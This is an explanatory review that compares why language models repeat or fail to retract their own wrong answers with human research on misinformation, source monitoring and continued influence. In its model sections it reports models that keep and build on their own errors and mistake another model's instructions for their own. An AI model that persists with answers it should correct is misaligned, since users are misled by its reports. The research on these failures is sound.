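The model does seem to contain some information about whether its answers are accurate. A different probe, trained on the model's answers to the same kind of question, separated right answers from wrong ones about 82% of the time. When the researchers used this probe to decide which way to steer each answer, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of its retractions were justified. However, the probe may have learned cues that work only for these questions.

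The belief score affects retraction partly by changing whether the model keeps writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after the answer 74% of the time on the birthplace questions. Steering it towards "wrong" reduced this to 0.2%, and the model typically went on to mention the person's birthplace or profession, which could expose the error. Just adding the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue, raised retractions of wrong answers from 26% to 57%. Adding the word made no real difference on the questions about children, so stopping early explains only part of the failure to retract.

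The researchers also tested whether the model fails to retract because it attends too little to its answer. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which sets how strongly the head draws on that token, and reads information from the token as a value vector. With the extra "is" in place, copying only the attention weights from a steered model into an unsteered one raised retractions from 57% to 59%. Copying only the value vectors raised them to 98%. Retraction therefore depends much more on the information the network has stored about the answer than on how strongly the heads attend to it.

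The evidence from mathematics is weaker. Yang and Jia took 188 school maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong and steered the model towards "wrong" around its first mistake. It then reached the right answer in 38% of them. Steering it towards "right" also led to the right answer in 18%, so disturbing the model at that point may have helped by itself. The study didn't cover reasoning models, and it looked at retractions immediately after an answer, not several turns later.

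### Repeated errors and new ones

Copying is the best-supported explanation for simple repetition. If a model copies earlier answers, it should repeat right answers as well as wrong ones, and right answers were repeated when Nam and colleagues injected them. The belief result helps explain why the error was still there to copy, since a model that doesn't recognise an answer as wrong is unlikely to withdraw it. The model may then build on the wrong answer, which produces inherited errors.

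Recognising an error doesn't always stop a model from following it. Cheng and colleagues found that a failed attempt still affected later solutions when the model had been told it was wrong, and even when the model had correctly judged it wrong itself. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that models often repeated an error after catching it in their own reasoning. A model's beliefs may determine whether it admits a mistake, but it can apparently keep copying the mistake after admitting it.

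Induced errors are harder to explain by copying, because the wrong answer, such as a total of 45 instead of 43, may not appear earlier in the transcript. Exposure bias and speaker inference both predict such errors. If exposure bias is the cause, the model hasn't learned well enough how to continue after an error, and the effect should shrink as models get better at predicting text. If speaker inference is the cause, the model has learned that errors tend to follow errors, and the effect should persist or grow as models improve.

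The running-total results fit speaker inference somewhat better, because earlier errors still harmed the largest models' later answers. Sinha and colleagues give a related explanation, that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation. But the larger models were also trained differently from the smaller ones, and the experiment did not measure whether they treated the assistant as careless.

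Several of these explanations could be true of the same model. Speaker inference concerns what the model predicts, and attention heads may be part of how it makes that prediction. For example, a model could fail to correct a wrong answer because its state marks the answer as right, then repeat it later because attention heads copy it. The same error could also make the next calculation less reliable because the assistant now resembles a careless speaker. Blocking the copying might then stop the old error from returning without making new errors less common.

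## How do people come to mistake a falsehood for a memory?

People also repeat falsehoods that they could once have rejected, and psychologists have studied this in experiments since the 1970s. In some experiments, the falsehood comes from someone else, as it does when a user misleads a chatbot. In others, people make it up themselves and later mistake it for something they saw.

### Working out where a memory came from

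*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the framework that most of this research uses. Its central idea is that people work out a memory's source from its contents when they recall it, because the memory has no label that gives its source. These contents may include perceptual detail, such as a colour or a voice, context, such as a place or a time of day, emotion, and traces of the person's own thinking, such as the effort of picturing something. Memories of real events tend to have more perceptual detail and context than memories of imagined events, which tend to have more traces of thinking.

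Reality monitoring means distinguishing what one perceived from what one only imagined or thought. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of deciding whether one took a medication or just thought about taking it. Reality monitoring is part of source monitoring, which also includes distinguishing between two outside sources, such as a tabloid and a news magazine.

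People usually judge quickly whether something is a real memory. A clear picture of the pill in their hand can seem like enough evidence that they took it. They can also check more carefully, such as by counting the pills that are left or noticing that the kitchen they remember is the one in their old flat. People often skip these checks because they take time and effort. The checks also depend on other memories and beliefs, which may also be wrong.

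Mistakes happen because memories from different sources can resemble each other. Suppose a witness remembers equal numbers of details she saw and details she imagined, and that 80% of the seen details are vivid but only 10% of the imagined ones are. Then 89% of her vivid details are ones she saw (80 out of 90). If she goes over the imagined details until 40% of them are vivid, that share falls to 67% (80 out of 120). She remembers what she saw as well as before, but vividness is now a less reliable sign that she saw something.

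In cryptomnesia, the opposite mistake, a person believes someone else's idea is their own because they remember the idea but not reading or hearing it.

### The stop sign and the yield sign

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports the best-known experiments on planted falsehoods. In the first, 195 students watched 30 colour slides of a road accident, each for about three seconds. In the slides, a red Datsun drives up to a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw a stop sign at the junction, and the rest saw a yield sign.

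The students then answered 20 questions about the slides. Question 17 was whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" or, for other students, at the yield sign. For 100 of the students, the question mentioned the wrong sign. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, everyone looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they thought they had seen before. Of the students whose question had mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

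This is an example of the misinformation effect, in which later false information makes people's memory reports less accurate. The 34-point gap overstates the effect, because naming the right sign helps people remember that sign. In a second experiment, 63% of students chose correctly after a question that mentioned no sign, compared with 70% after a question that named the right sign and 43% after one that named the wrong sign. Each group had only 30 students, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that most of the gap comes from the falsehood.

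FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in a public record of repeated experiments, lists one replication of the effect, by Wiechert and colleagues in 2025. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than those who had not been misled.

Loftus and colleagues also varied the timing, with 648 students. Some took the final test immediately and others up to a week later. Of those tested later, half answered the questionnaire right after the slides and half just before the test. Misleading questions did more harm just before the test, when 31.5% of the misled students chose correctly, compared with 46% when the questions came right after the slides. After a long gap, the students had largely forgotten the slides but had only just read the questionnaire. Other researchers had found that false information did more harm when it came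 early, in an experiment about a famous person instead of a traffic sign. Neither group could explain the difference.

Students rated how sure they were of each choice, and they were generally surer when they were right. But those who had read about the wrong sign just before the test were surer of their wrong choices than of their right ones.

### Was the original memory damaged?

Loftus and colleagues thought the false sign became part of the memory of the accident. It might replace the real sign, or it might form a new and stronger memory that kept people from retrieving the old one. They admitted that they couldn't tell from their data which was right. Nobody can prove that the original memory is gone, because someone can always argue that the right cue would bring it back.

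They tried to rule out two simpler explanations. One was that the students never noticed the sign, so the questionnaire merely filled a gap in their memory. To check, they had 90 other students watch the slides and then fill in a sketch of the junction. When the sketch included a car near the junction to draw attention there, 60% of those who had seen the stop sign and 52% of those who had seen the yield sign put in the right sign. Many students had therefore noticed the sign, but perhaps not all.

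The other explanation was that the students remembered the real sign but went along with the questionnaire, either to please the experimenter or because they trusted it more than themselves. After the test in the second experiment, Loftus and colleagues explained the purpose of the study and asked the students which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 who had been misled and had chosen wrongly, only two said that they had seen one sign and read about the other. That counts against the idea that most were knowingly going along with the questionnaire. But these students had picked the wrong slide shortly before, so they would have had to contradict themselves to say that they remembered the real sign.

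In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the effect could appear even if the false information did nothing to the original memory. They reasoned that people who don't remember the original detail will guess if they haven't been given false information, and half of them will guess right. If they have been given it, some will remember the suggested detail and choose that, so fewer will answer correctly.

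In another experiment by Loftus and colleagues, 80 participants saw slides of a different accident that included, for example, a pair of skis leaning against a tree. They then read a description that sometimes mentioned a shovel instead. They chose the right slide 71% of the time when the description didn't mention the object and 55% of the time when it named the wrong one.

Suppose 42 of 100 people remember the skis. If the other 58 guess, 29 of them will be right, so 71 people will answer correctly. Now suppose the description mentioned a shovel. The same 42 still remember the skis, but 31 of the others remember reading about a shovel and choose it. The remaining 27 guess, and 13 or 14 are right, so about 55 people answer correctly. These assumed numbers reproduce both results without anyone having lost a memory.

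McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test. In their slides, a man hid a stolen calculator under a hammer, and the misleading text called the tool a screwdriver. The test then offered a choice between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. People who had read the misleading text did about as well as people who had read nothing misleading. If reading about a screwdriver had erased the hammer from their memories, more of them would have had to guess, and they would have scored worse.

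Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in their reply, *The Fate of Memory*, accepted part of this argument. They agreed that a test that includes the suggested item makes it hard to tell whether memory itself is impaired, since people might choose that item to oblige the experimenter, because they never noticed the original, or because their memory has changed. But McCloskey and Zaragoza's test, which leaves out the suggested item, may miss some harm. In a later experiment, misled people were as accurate as others on such a test but took longer to answer, whether they were right or wrong, apparently because the false information was interfering.

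A third explanation comes from source monitoring. People may remember both the hammer and the screwdriver and wrongly think that they saw the screwdriver in the slides. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Choice between hammer and wrench | Where people think the screwdriver came from |
|---|---|---|
| The false detail overwrites the real one | Worse than for people who weren't misled | The slides |
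| People guess, or go along with the text | No worse | The text |
| People mistake the source | No worse | The slides |

Zaragoza and Lane (1994) gave people false details about an event they had seen, then asked whether they remembered seeing those details. Over five experiments, people often said that they did. They made this mistake more often when the false detail came in a question about the event than when it came in a written account. A question makes people picture the scene to answer it, which gives the false detail some of the visual detail of a real memory.

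This is good evidence that people confuse sources, and guessing or a wish to please can't easily account for it. The real memory may still be harmed in some cases. The slower answers suggest some interference, and experiments with yes-or-no tests have also found distorted reports. The results of those experiments favour interference or trouble retrieving the original memory, but they can't rule out overwriting in some cases. All of these factors may contribute to the 41% in the stop-sign experiment, because its design doesn't separate them.

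### Answers that witnesses invent

In these experiments the experimenter supplied the falsehood. The closest human counterpart to a model's own errors is research on forced confabulation, in which an interviewer presses people to invent an answer. Ackil and Zaragoza began this research in 1998 with children aged six to ten and college students. Everyone watched nine minutes of a film and then answered questions, some of them about things the film clearly didn't show. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other was told to answer only when certain.

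Later, participants took a source test, in which they reported whether they remembered discussing each detail in the interview and seeing it in the film. People who had been made to invent details sometimes said they had seen them in the film, and children did so more than college students.

Source monitoring offers one explanation. A person who describes a scene that never took place has to imagine it, filling in places, objects and colours. They may later recall these details but forget the effort of making them up.

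*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) combined 25 comparisons from 12 studies. The studies measured false memories in different ways, so the paper expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. The average difference was 0.61 standard deviations, though the true average could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.21 and 1.00. Individual comparisons varied even more.

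That average combines two kinds of comparison. Sixteen compared forced invention with no invention, and their average effect was 0.87. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the forced condition would be higher than one from the control condition about 73% of the time. In the other nine, both groups had to respond to every question, but one group could respond "I do not know". The average effect there was −0.36, meaning that inventions people made freely reappeared more often than forced ones.

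Riesthuis and colleagues advise caution partly because the effect was large when the same people took part in both conditions (1.12) but uncertain when researchers compared separate groups (0.32, with a range that includes zero). Mixing free and forced inventions may explain much of this difference. The comparisons with free inventions made up half of the 18 between separate groups, and they pull the average down even if forcing people to invent an answer reliably creates false memories.

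Their other concern, which is harder to answer, is that the interviewer's question can itself be misinformation. In one study, a suspect's shirt had no logo, but the interviewer asked which logo was on it, implying that there was one. A witness who later remembers a logo may have got the idea from the interviewer and invented only the design. To measure what inventing the design adds, a study would need a comparison group that heard about the logo but didn't have to describe it.

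The result for free inventions is also complicated, because people who could have said "I do not know" but answered anyway may have believed their answer from the start. They might have given it again later even if they had first kept it to themselves. The studies also counted how often people repeated an answer, which someone might do because they remember giving it, without any impression of having seen the thing. A source test can distinguish these two reasons better than a repeated question can.

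An interviewer's approval makes people more likely to mistake their own invented answers for memories. In a 2001 study by Zaragoza and colleagues, interviewers confirmed some invented answers with phrases such as "That's right" and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." A week later, people had more false memories based on the confirmed answers, were more confident about those answers, and were more likely to give the same details again.

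People can come to remember whole invented events, though this seems to take longer. Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) showed people a film in which a camp counsellor stands up, loses her balance and knocks food off a table. An interviewer then said that a prank had made her fall, and pressed them to say what the prank was and who was behind it. After a week, people who knew that some questions had been about things that never happened showed no clear effect. After eight weeks, many described the prank as part of the film, including some who had rejected it at one week. As memories of the film and the interview fade, people have fewer details to help them tell the two apart.

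The prank also gave people a reason for the fall. Chrobak and Zaragoza later proposed that people are more likely to develop a false memory of something they invented if it helps explain something that really happened. If so, an invented detail unrelated to the rest of the scene should be less likely to last.

### Wrong answers on tests

Students also pick wrong answers when nobody is pressing them to make anything up. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, gave students a multiple-choice test and then a general knowledge test that required them to produce the answers themselves. Taking the first test greatly improved their recall of the facts it had covered, but it also led them to give some of its wrong options as answers, despite a warning not to guess. The more wrong options a question had offered, the smaller the benefit and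 the more often students gave one of them later.

Students who choose a wrong option on a multiple-choice test might give it again later. In *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing*, Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) attribute this to faulty reasoning more than to familiarity. A student who works out a wrong answer from what they know may now believe it, or may reason the same way next time. If the student instead repeats an option because it is familiar, having forgotten that it was only one of several choices, that is a source error. Marsh, Roediger and colleagues also conclude that the benefits of testing outweigh this drawback.

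Students are less likely to learn wrong answers from a multiple-choice test if they are told the right ones. In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008), Butler and Roediger had students read passages and take a multiple-choice test on them. Students received feedback immediately, after a delay or not at all. On a later test, those who had received feedback at either time gave more right answers and fewer of the wrong answers from the first test. Unlike the approval that Zaragoza and colleagues studied, this feedback corrected wrong answers instead of endorsing them.

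### Falsehoods that outlast their correction

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), however, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied a case where a correction often fails. Their participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet near where the fire started had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later one corrected this, saying that the closet had been empty.

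The participants then answered questions that left room for inference, such as why the fire had been so intense. Many still mentioned the paint and gas, even though most of these people could report the correction when asked about it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

The false message influenced participants about as much when the correction came immediately after it as when the correction came later. This suggests that its influence didn't depend on participants having already built up a picture of the fire that they couldn't fully revise. The paint and gas had much less influence when they were mentioned only incidentally, with no suggestion that they had fed the fire.

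People mentioned the paint and gas much less often when the messages also reported evidence of arson, which gave them another explanation for the fire. Saying only that the closet was empty removes the reason for the intense fire without supplying a new one, and people seem to prefer a discredited reason to none. The prank in the camp film would likewise have given its witnesses an explanation.

This effect differs from a source error. A misled witness in the stop-sign experiment may believe that the yield sign was in the slides, and learning that it came from the questionnaire would remove the reason for that belief. A reader of the warehouse story can know which message mentioned the paint and which withdrew it, yet still use the paint to explain the heat.

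Some continued influence may be reasonable. A reader who doubts the correction and thinks the first message could have been right, perhaps because the fire was so intense, has some grounds for still considering the paint. Another reader may accept the correction but still name the paint when asked for a cause. Both readers can give the same answers to the inference questions, so researchers need to ask whether people believe the correction as well as whether they remember it.

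## Is this a source-monitoring failure like the human one?

A witness who wrongly remembers a yield sign may have forgotten where she learned about it. When a model builds on its own wrong total, the transcript still has an assistant tag in front of that total. This suggests that models, unlike people, still have the source of a falsehood but give the falsehood too much weight anyway. That is right only if models register the tags and the tags make little difference to how models treat an error.

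*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) proposes borrowing the term "source amnesia" from memory research to describe some model errors. In its example, LLaMA-2 7B described detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then cited a nonexistent paper as its source. The comparison is reasonable for knowledge from training, since a model's weights don't include a list of the texts each fact came from. But one invented citation is weak evidence of source amnesia, because the model may just have produced text that looks like a typical citation. Statements in a conversation are different because each one has a tag that identifies the speaker.

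### Do models register who said what?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested 25 open models from 14 developers on 150 short, neutral descriptions. They put each description into a conversation three times, under the assistant's tag, the user's and the system's. Only the tag and any formatting the template adds to it changed, so any difference in how a model processed the text had to come from those. The models hadn't written the descriptions, so the experiment tests the effect of the tag, not of real authorship.

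The researchers compared each model's internal states for the three versions, layer by layer, using the ratio

R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system),

where D is the distance between the states for two versions. R is about 1 if all three versions are equally far apart. It is small if the user's and system's versions are close together and the assistant's stands apart. Li and colleagues counted a layer as marking the model's own messages if R was smaller than the matching ratios for the other two roles in at least 80% of the test texts. By this standard, 13 of the 25 models had an internal mark for their own messages. In Qwen3.8-27B, every one of the 64 layers had it.

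Seven models could also recognise their own messages when asked who wrote them. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others. All seven were among the 13 models with the mark, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. The other six models with the mark couldn't say which messages were theirs.

The test for recognition was lenient. A model passed if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for its own messages than for anyone else's. On the texts from the later experiments, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B answered "you" for only 24% of its own messages and GLM-5.3-Flash for only 38%.

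To find out whether the models used the mark, Li and colleagues overwrote it. In each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant's and user's versions of a message differed most, then copied the values along those directions from one version to the other. When the user's values were copied into the models' own messages, each of the six edited models claimed no more than 7% of them. The reverse edit made models claim the user's messages, but to varying degrees. It raised the rate at which gpt-oss-20b claimed them 60% of the way to its usual rate for its own messages, compared with only 9% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The edited models could still repeat a number from the message and multiply two others, so the edits hadn't damaged them in general.

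The mark also affected what some models did when nobody asked who wrote a message. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model then had to act as the chooser if the message was under its own tag, or guess if it was under the user's. In one version of the game, removing the mark made gpt-oss-120b switch roles every time. The same edit never changed the role of Qwen3.8-27B when it answered without reasoning, although it had stopped that model from claiming to have written the message. The edits didn't change the tag, so Qwen3.8-27B may have used it to determine its role.

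Recognition can depend on small details of formatting. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning section to the assistant's earlier messages. When the researchers left this section out and the model answered without reasoning first, the probability that it claimed its own messages fell from 79% to 10%, even though the word "assistant" was still there. Two older Qwen models with the same design had no mark, which suggests that the mark comes from training.

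A developer can write a message that is tagged as the model's, and some models can detect this. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in a random word as their answer. When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say it, the models typically called it an accident.

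Lindsey then added the model's internal representation of the random word to its processing of the original sentence. This made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to say that it had meant the word and make up a reason for it. Adding the same representation after the answer had no similar effect. The model seems to check whether the word fits what its earlier internal states were leading to. This doesn't require a lasting memory, because the model can recompute those states from the transcript.

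This check can expose a word that doesn't fit the context, but it probably catches few of the errors a model makes by itself. The states before such an error were leading up to it, so the wrong answer will look intended.

In a related experiment, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their processing and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). These models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably name the concept, and they often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". This is nearly the reverse of a human source error, in which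 a person remembers the content but not where it came from.

### Models that mistake another's instructions for their own

Under some conditions, models make an error much like the human one. When a model reads a text, its attention heads store numbers for each token in what is called the key-value cache. In some systems, one model reads another's cache directly instead of exchanging text with it. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether the receiving model can still tell which information came from which model.

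Two copies of the same model each read a card about choosing a delivery service. One card told its reader to choose the fastest delivery, and the other the most reliable. Only the first card mentioned a surcharge. The second copy then read the first copy's cache and answered questions. It gave the right surcharge every time, so it had received the information in the cache. But when asked which priority it had been assigned, it named the first copy's priority in 49.3% of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, about the rate expected from a model that didn't track which priority belonged to which copy. These errors occurred even though the cache contained the first copy's name.

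The errors arose partly because a cache records where each token stood in its text, and the two cards occupied the same positions. When Xu moved the partner's cache in front of the receiver's own, the error rate fell to 5.0% in Qwen but only to 43.4% in Llama. Even Qwen still didn't assign the two priorities correctly. When asked for the partner's priority, it was right in 12.8% of answers after the move, compared with 17.3% before. The models couldn't reliably detect the mix-up either. With a stronger link, Qwen reported an inserted memory in 96.1% of answers when the memory was the partner's and in 93.9% when it was a copy of Qwen's own.

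Xu likens this to cryptomnesia in people who take turns naming examples in a group and later remember some of their partners' examples as their own. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't fit ordinary conversations, where each message has its own position and tag. When the models received the partner's thoughts as normal text labeled with the partner's name, neither ever mistook the partner's priority for its own. Without the name, Qwen made this mistake in 14.6% of answers and Llama in none.

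### Does ownership change whether a model corrects an error?

Models could register who said something without treating it any differently. Tsui's Self-Correction Bench tests this by putting the same error under the assistant's tag or in the user's message. Tsui calls the difference in correction the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in the model's own message) / P(right final answer | same error in the user's message).

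On the school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time when the error was its own and 65.2% of the time when it was the user's. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. A value of zero would mean the model was right equally often in both cases.

Across 14 open models without reasoning and the three test sets, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui also found it in Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%). The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer on average:

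| Where the error was | Simple questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| In the model's own message | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| In its own message, followed by "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| In its own message, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

The models varied widely around these averages. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own message, while Qwen3-14B with reasoning off corrected 0.4%. The formula can also make a small difference in accuracy look large. On the harder maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 88.9%, but its accuracy differed by only 16 percentage points because it rarely corrected the user's errors either.

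One of the 14 models, Microsoft's phi-4, was also in the study by Li and colleagues. It had the internal mark but couldn't identify which messages were its own. In Tsui's test, it solved 71% of the harder maths problems when the error was in the user's message and 9% when the error was in its own message. The tag can therefore strongly affect a model that doesn't identify its own messages when asked.

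However, the two conditions differ in more than ownership. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new reply, but when it is in the model's own message, the answer already looks finished and the normal next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role from the position in the conversation. Yang and Jia's experiment suggests that position matters, since adding the word "is" after a wrong answer increased retractions on one set of questions.

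Adding "Wait" also makes the model continue, and it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The models evidently could correct most of these errors but didn't.

Tsui also looked for the effect of the role inside two models. The average difference between a model's internal states at the end of its own error and at the end of the same error from the user gives a "conversational-role direction". Subtracting this direction makes the model process its own error more as if it came from the user. At a moderate strength, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, still far below the 65.2% it achieved when the errors came from the user. A random direction had no effect. The direction came from the school maths problems but also worked on the other two test sets. "Wait" hardly moved the internal state in this direction, so it must work mostly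 in another way.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five collections of examples for training chat models without reasoning, at least three quarters of the examples had no words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about maths, yet the model improved on maths too, which suggests that it learned a general habit of correction.

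Some of that 76% comes from the formula. Training made the model less accurate at correcting the user's errors on two of the three test sets, and this drop shrinks the blind spot without making the model any better at correcting its own. On school maths, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% with the model's own errors and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% with the user's. The blind spot after training is 35%, but it would have been 44% if accuracy with the user's errors had stayed the same.

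The formula is uninformative for the natural errors because the models had corrected none of them in their own messages. The blind spot would therefore be 100% however few of these errors the models caught in the user's message. When the errors were moved to the user's message, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, a much smaller gain than the average for injected errors.

### A mathematical explanation that doesn't work

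Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain the blind spot with a general theory of how errors grow. In their model of text generation, each token passes an internal state to the next, and a matrix at each step enlarges or shrinks any error in that state. The spectral radius of the product of these matrices, ρ, determines whether errors eventually grow or die away when the product acts on them repeatedly. According to the theory, a model has a blind spot if, and only if, ρ is at least 1.

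The theory doesn't describe how these models work, because each token starts a new computation that draws on earlier tokens through attention, rather than continuing from a single state passed along by the previous token. More seriously, the theory gives no role to the tag. In Tsui's test, the same network processes the same erroneous text in both conditions, so a property of the network alone can't explain why the model corrects the error in only one of them.

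The explanation of "Wait" also conflicts with the rest of the theory. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a word triggers self-correction if its relative effect on the internal state is greater than

(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

If ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work on any model with a blind spot. To show that "Wait" fits the formula, the paper uses ρ = 0.95, a value at which its theory predicts no blind spot to remove. The paper also reports an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, but the four rates it lists (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%.

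### Sticking to an earlier answer

A fairer test of ownership would let the model reconsider a finished answer in a new turn. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then let it answer again with its first answer either shown or replaced by "xx". They also told it that another model agreed, disagreed or had an answer they weren't showing, and how accurate that other model was. The other model was fictional, so they could choose its answers.

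The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B changed its answer:

| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds of advice, with the first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing its first answer made the model much less likely to change it, but only when the answer was presented as its own. An answer presented as coming from another model of similar size had no measurable effect. Giving some weight to an earlier answer could be reasonable, since it is evidence of what the model concluded before, but the other model's answer should then have carried some weight too. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed their answers less when they could see them.

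Simple copying doesn't explain this result. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and in some cases replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its right ones, so its answers still depended on the question. But it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers to a question that it otherwise always got right. Some of the advice it received supported those wrong answers, so the false history wasn't the only cause.

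A general preference for the transcript over the weights doesn't explain the effect either. In another version, the researchers invented the cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the transcript contained everything the model needed. The model still changed its answer only 17.2% of the time when it could see that answer, compared with 33.2% when it couldn't.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. If a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 56% under Bayes' rule. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have, compared with about 1.1 times for supporting advice. A model can therefore give too much weight both to its own answer and to someone else's. This may help explain why one wrong suggestion from the user often did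 more damage than three wrong answers from the assistant in Nam and colleagues' tests.

People show a similar bias towards their own choices, and Kumaran and colleagues note that this bias also depends on people having made the choice themselves. The bias is easier to measure in models, because a researcher can delete a model's first answer but can't make a person forget theirs.

### How far the comparison with people goes

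The table compares what memory research has found in people with the evidence from models:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Memories change and lose detail | The exact words stay in the transcript until software removes them |
| Source label | None, so people infer the source from what they remember | Each message has a role tag, but not all models can report it |
| Delay | Source errors can become more common as details fade | The words and the tag don't fade, though models may neglect text in the middle of a conversation |
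| Own and others' statements | People can mistake their own inventions for things they saw | Models correct fewer errors in their own messages, but a user's false claim can do more damage |
| Repetition | Going over an imagined detail can make it seem more real | More copies of a wrong answer make the model more likely to repeat it |
| Retraction | A falsehood can affect people's reasoning even when they remember the correction | A failed attempt can affect a model's next attempt even when the model has judged it wrong |

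A model can read its first message as exactly as its latest one, so its record of a conversation can't fade the way memory of the camp film did over eight weeks. But the tag might have less influence on text far away from it. In Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues found that the difference between the assistant's and the user's version was as large in the last third of a message as in the first. Their messages were only about 50 to 65 tokens long, however, so this result is weak evidence about conversations of many thousands of tokens.

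Repetition may have similar effects in people and language models for different reasons. Repeatedly imagining a scene makes it more vivid to a person. Repeating an answer gives a model more examples to copy, which would increase the error even if the model always identified the speaker correctly. The answer doesn't become more vivid, and every copy still has the tag showing who said it.

The closest match between people and models is in how they respond to a retraction. Neither the continued influence effect nor the result from Cheng and colleagues requires any confusion about sources. But the causes may differ. Readers of the warehouse story seem to keep relying on the detail about the paint because it explains the fire, while a model may be copying the form of a solution that explains nothing.

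People can know exactly where a falsehood came from and still use it. In the tests by Tsui and by Kumaran and colleagues, identical text affected models differently depending on whose it was supposed to be, and the models gave some answers more weight because those answers were their own. This would not happen if models simply gave too much weight to everything in the transcript. It is therefore too simple to say that people lose the source while models overweight the content.

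Some models may also make poor use of the tag. Li and colleagues found no internal mark for a model's own messages in 12 of the 25 models they studied, although their measure could miss other ways of registering the roles. Xu cites work by Ye and colleagues in which models judged the source of a text by how it sounded rather than by its labelled role. People also judge the source of a memory by its qualities, so models that judge text by how it sounds would be closer to human source monitoring than the contrast suggests.

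Even perfect information about sources would help a model less than it helps a witness. Learning that the yield sign came from the questionnaire gives the witness a reason to doubt it. Labeling a total as the model's own gives no such reason, because its right and wrong totals would have the same label. A record of how the model reached each total, including whether it calculated or guessed, would help more. Human memories can contain traces of the thinking that produced them, but a reasoning model loses such traces when software removes its reasoning from earlier turns.

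## Do warnings help?

A chatbot user can warn the model in one sentence that some of its earlier answers may be wrong, even without knowing which ones. An interviewer can do much the same for a witness who may have read false details. Unlike deleting the error, a warning leaves everything useful in the transcript.

### Warning people

In an early test, Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982) had participants read a report about an event they had seen, with some false details in it. Either before or after the reading, the researchers told some participants that the police cadet who wrote the report was inexperienced. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) says that only the earlier warning reduced the misinformation effect, and that it did not eliminate it. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) add that people warned just before the report read it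 more slowly, which Greene and colleagues took as a sign that they were examining it more carefully. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (Karanian, Thomas and Race, 2024) also describes early warnings as significantly reducing the effect.

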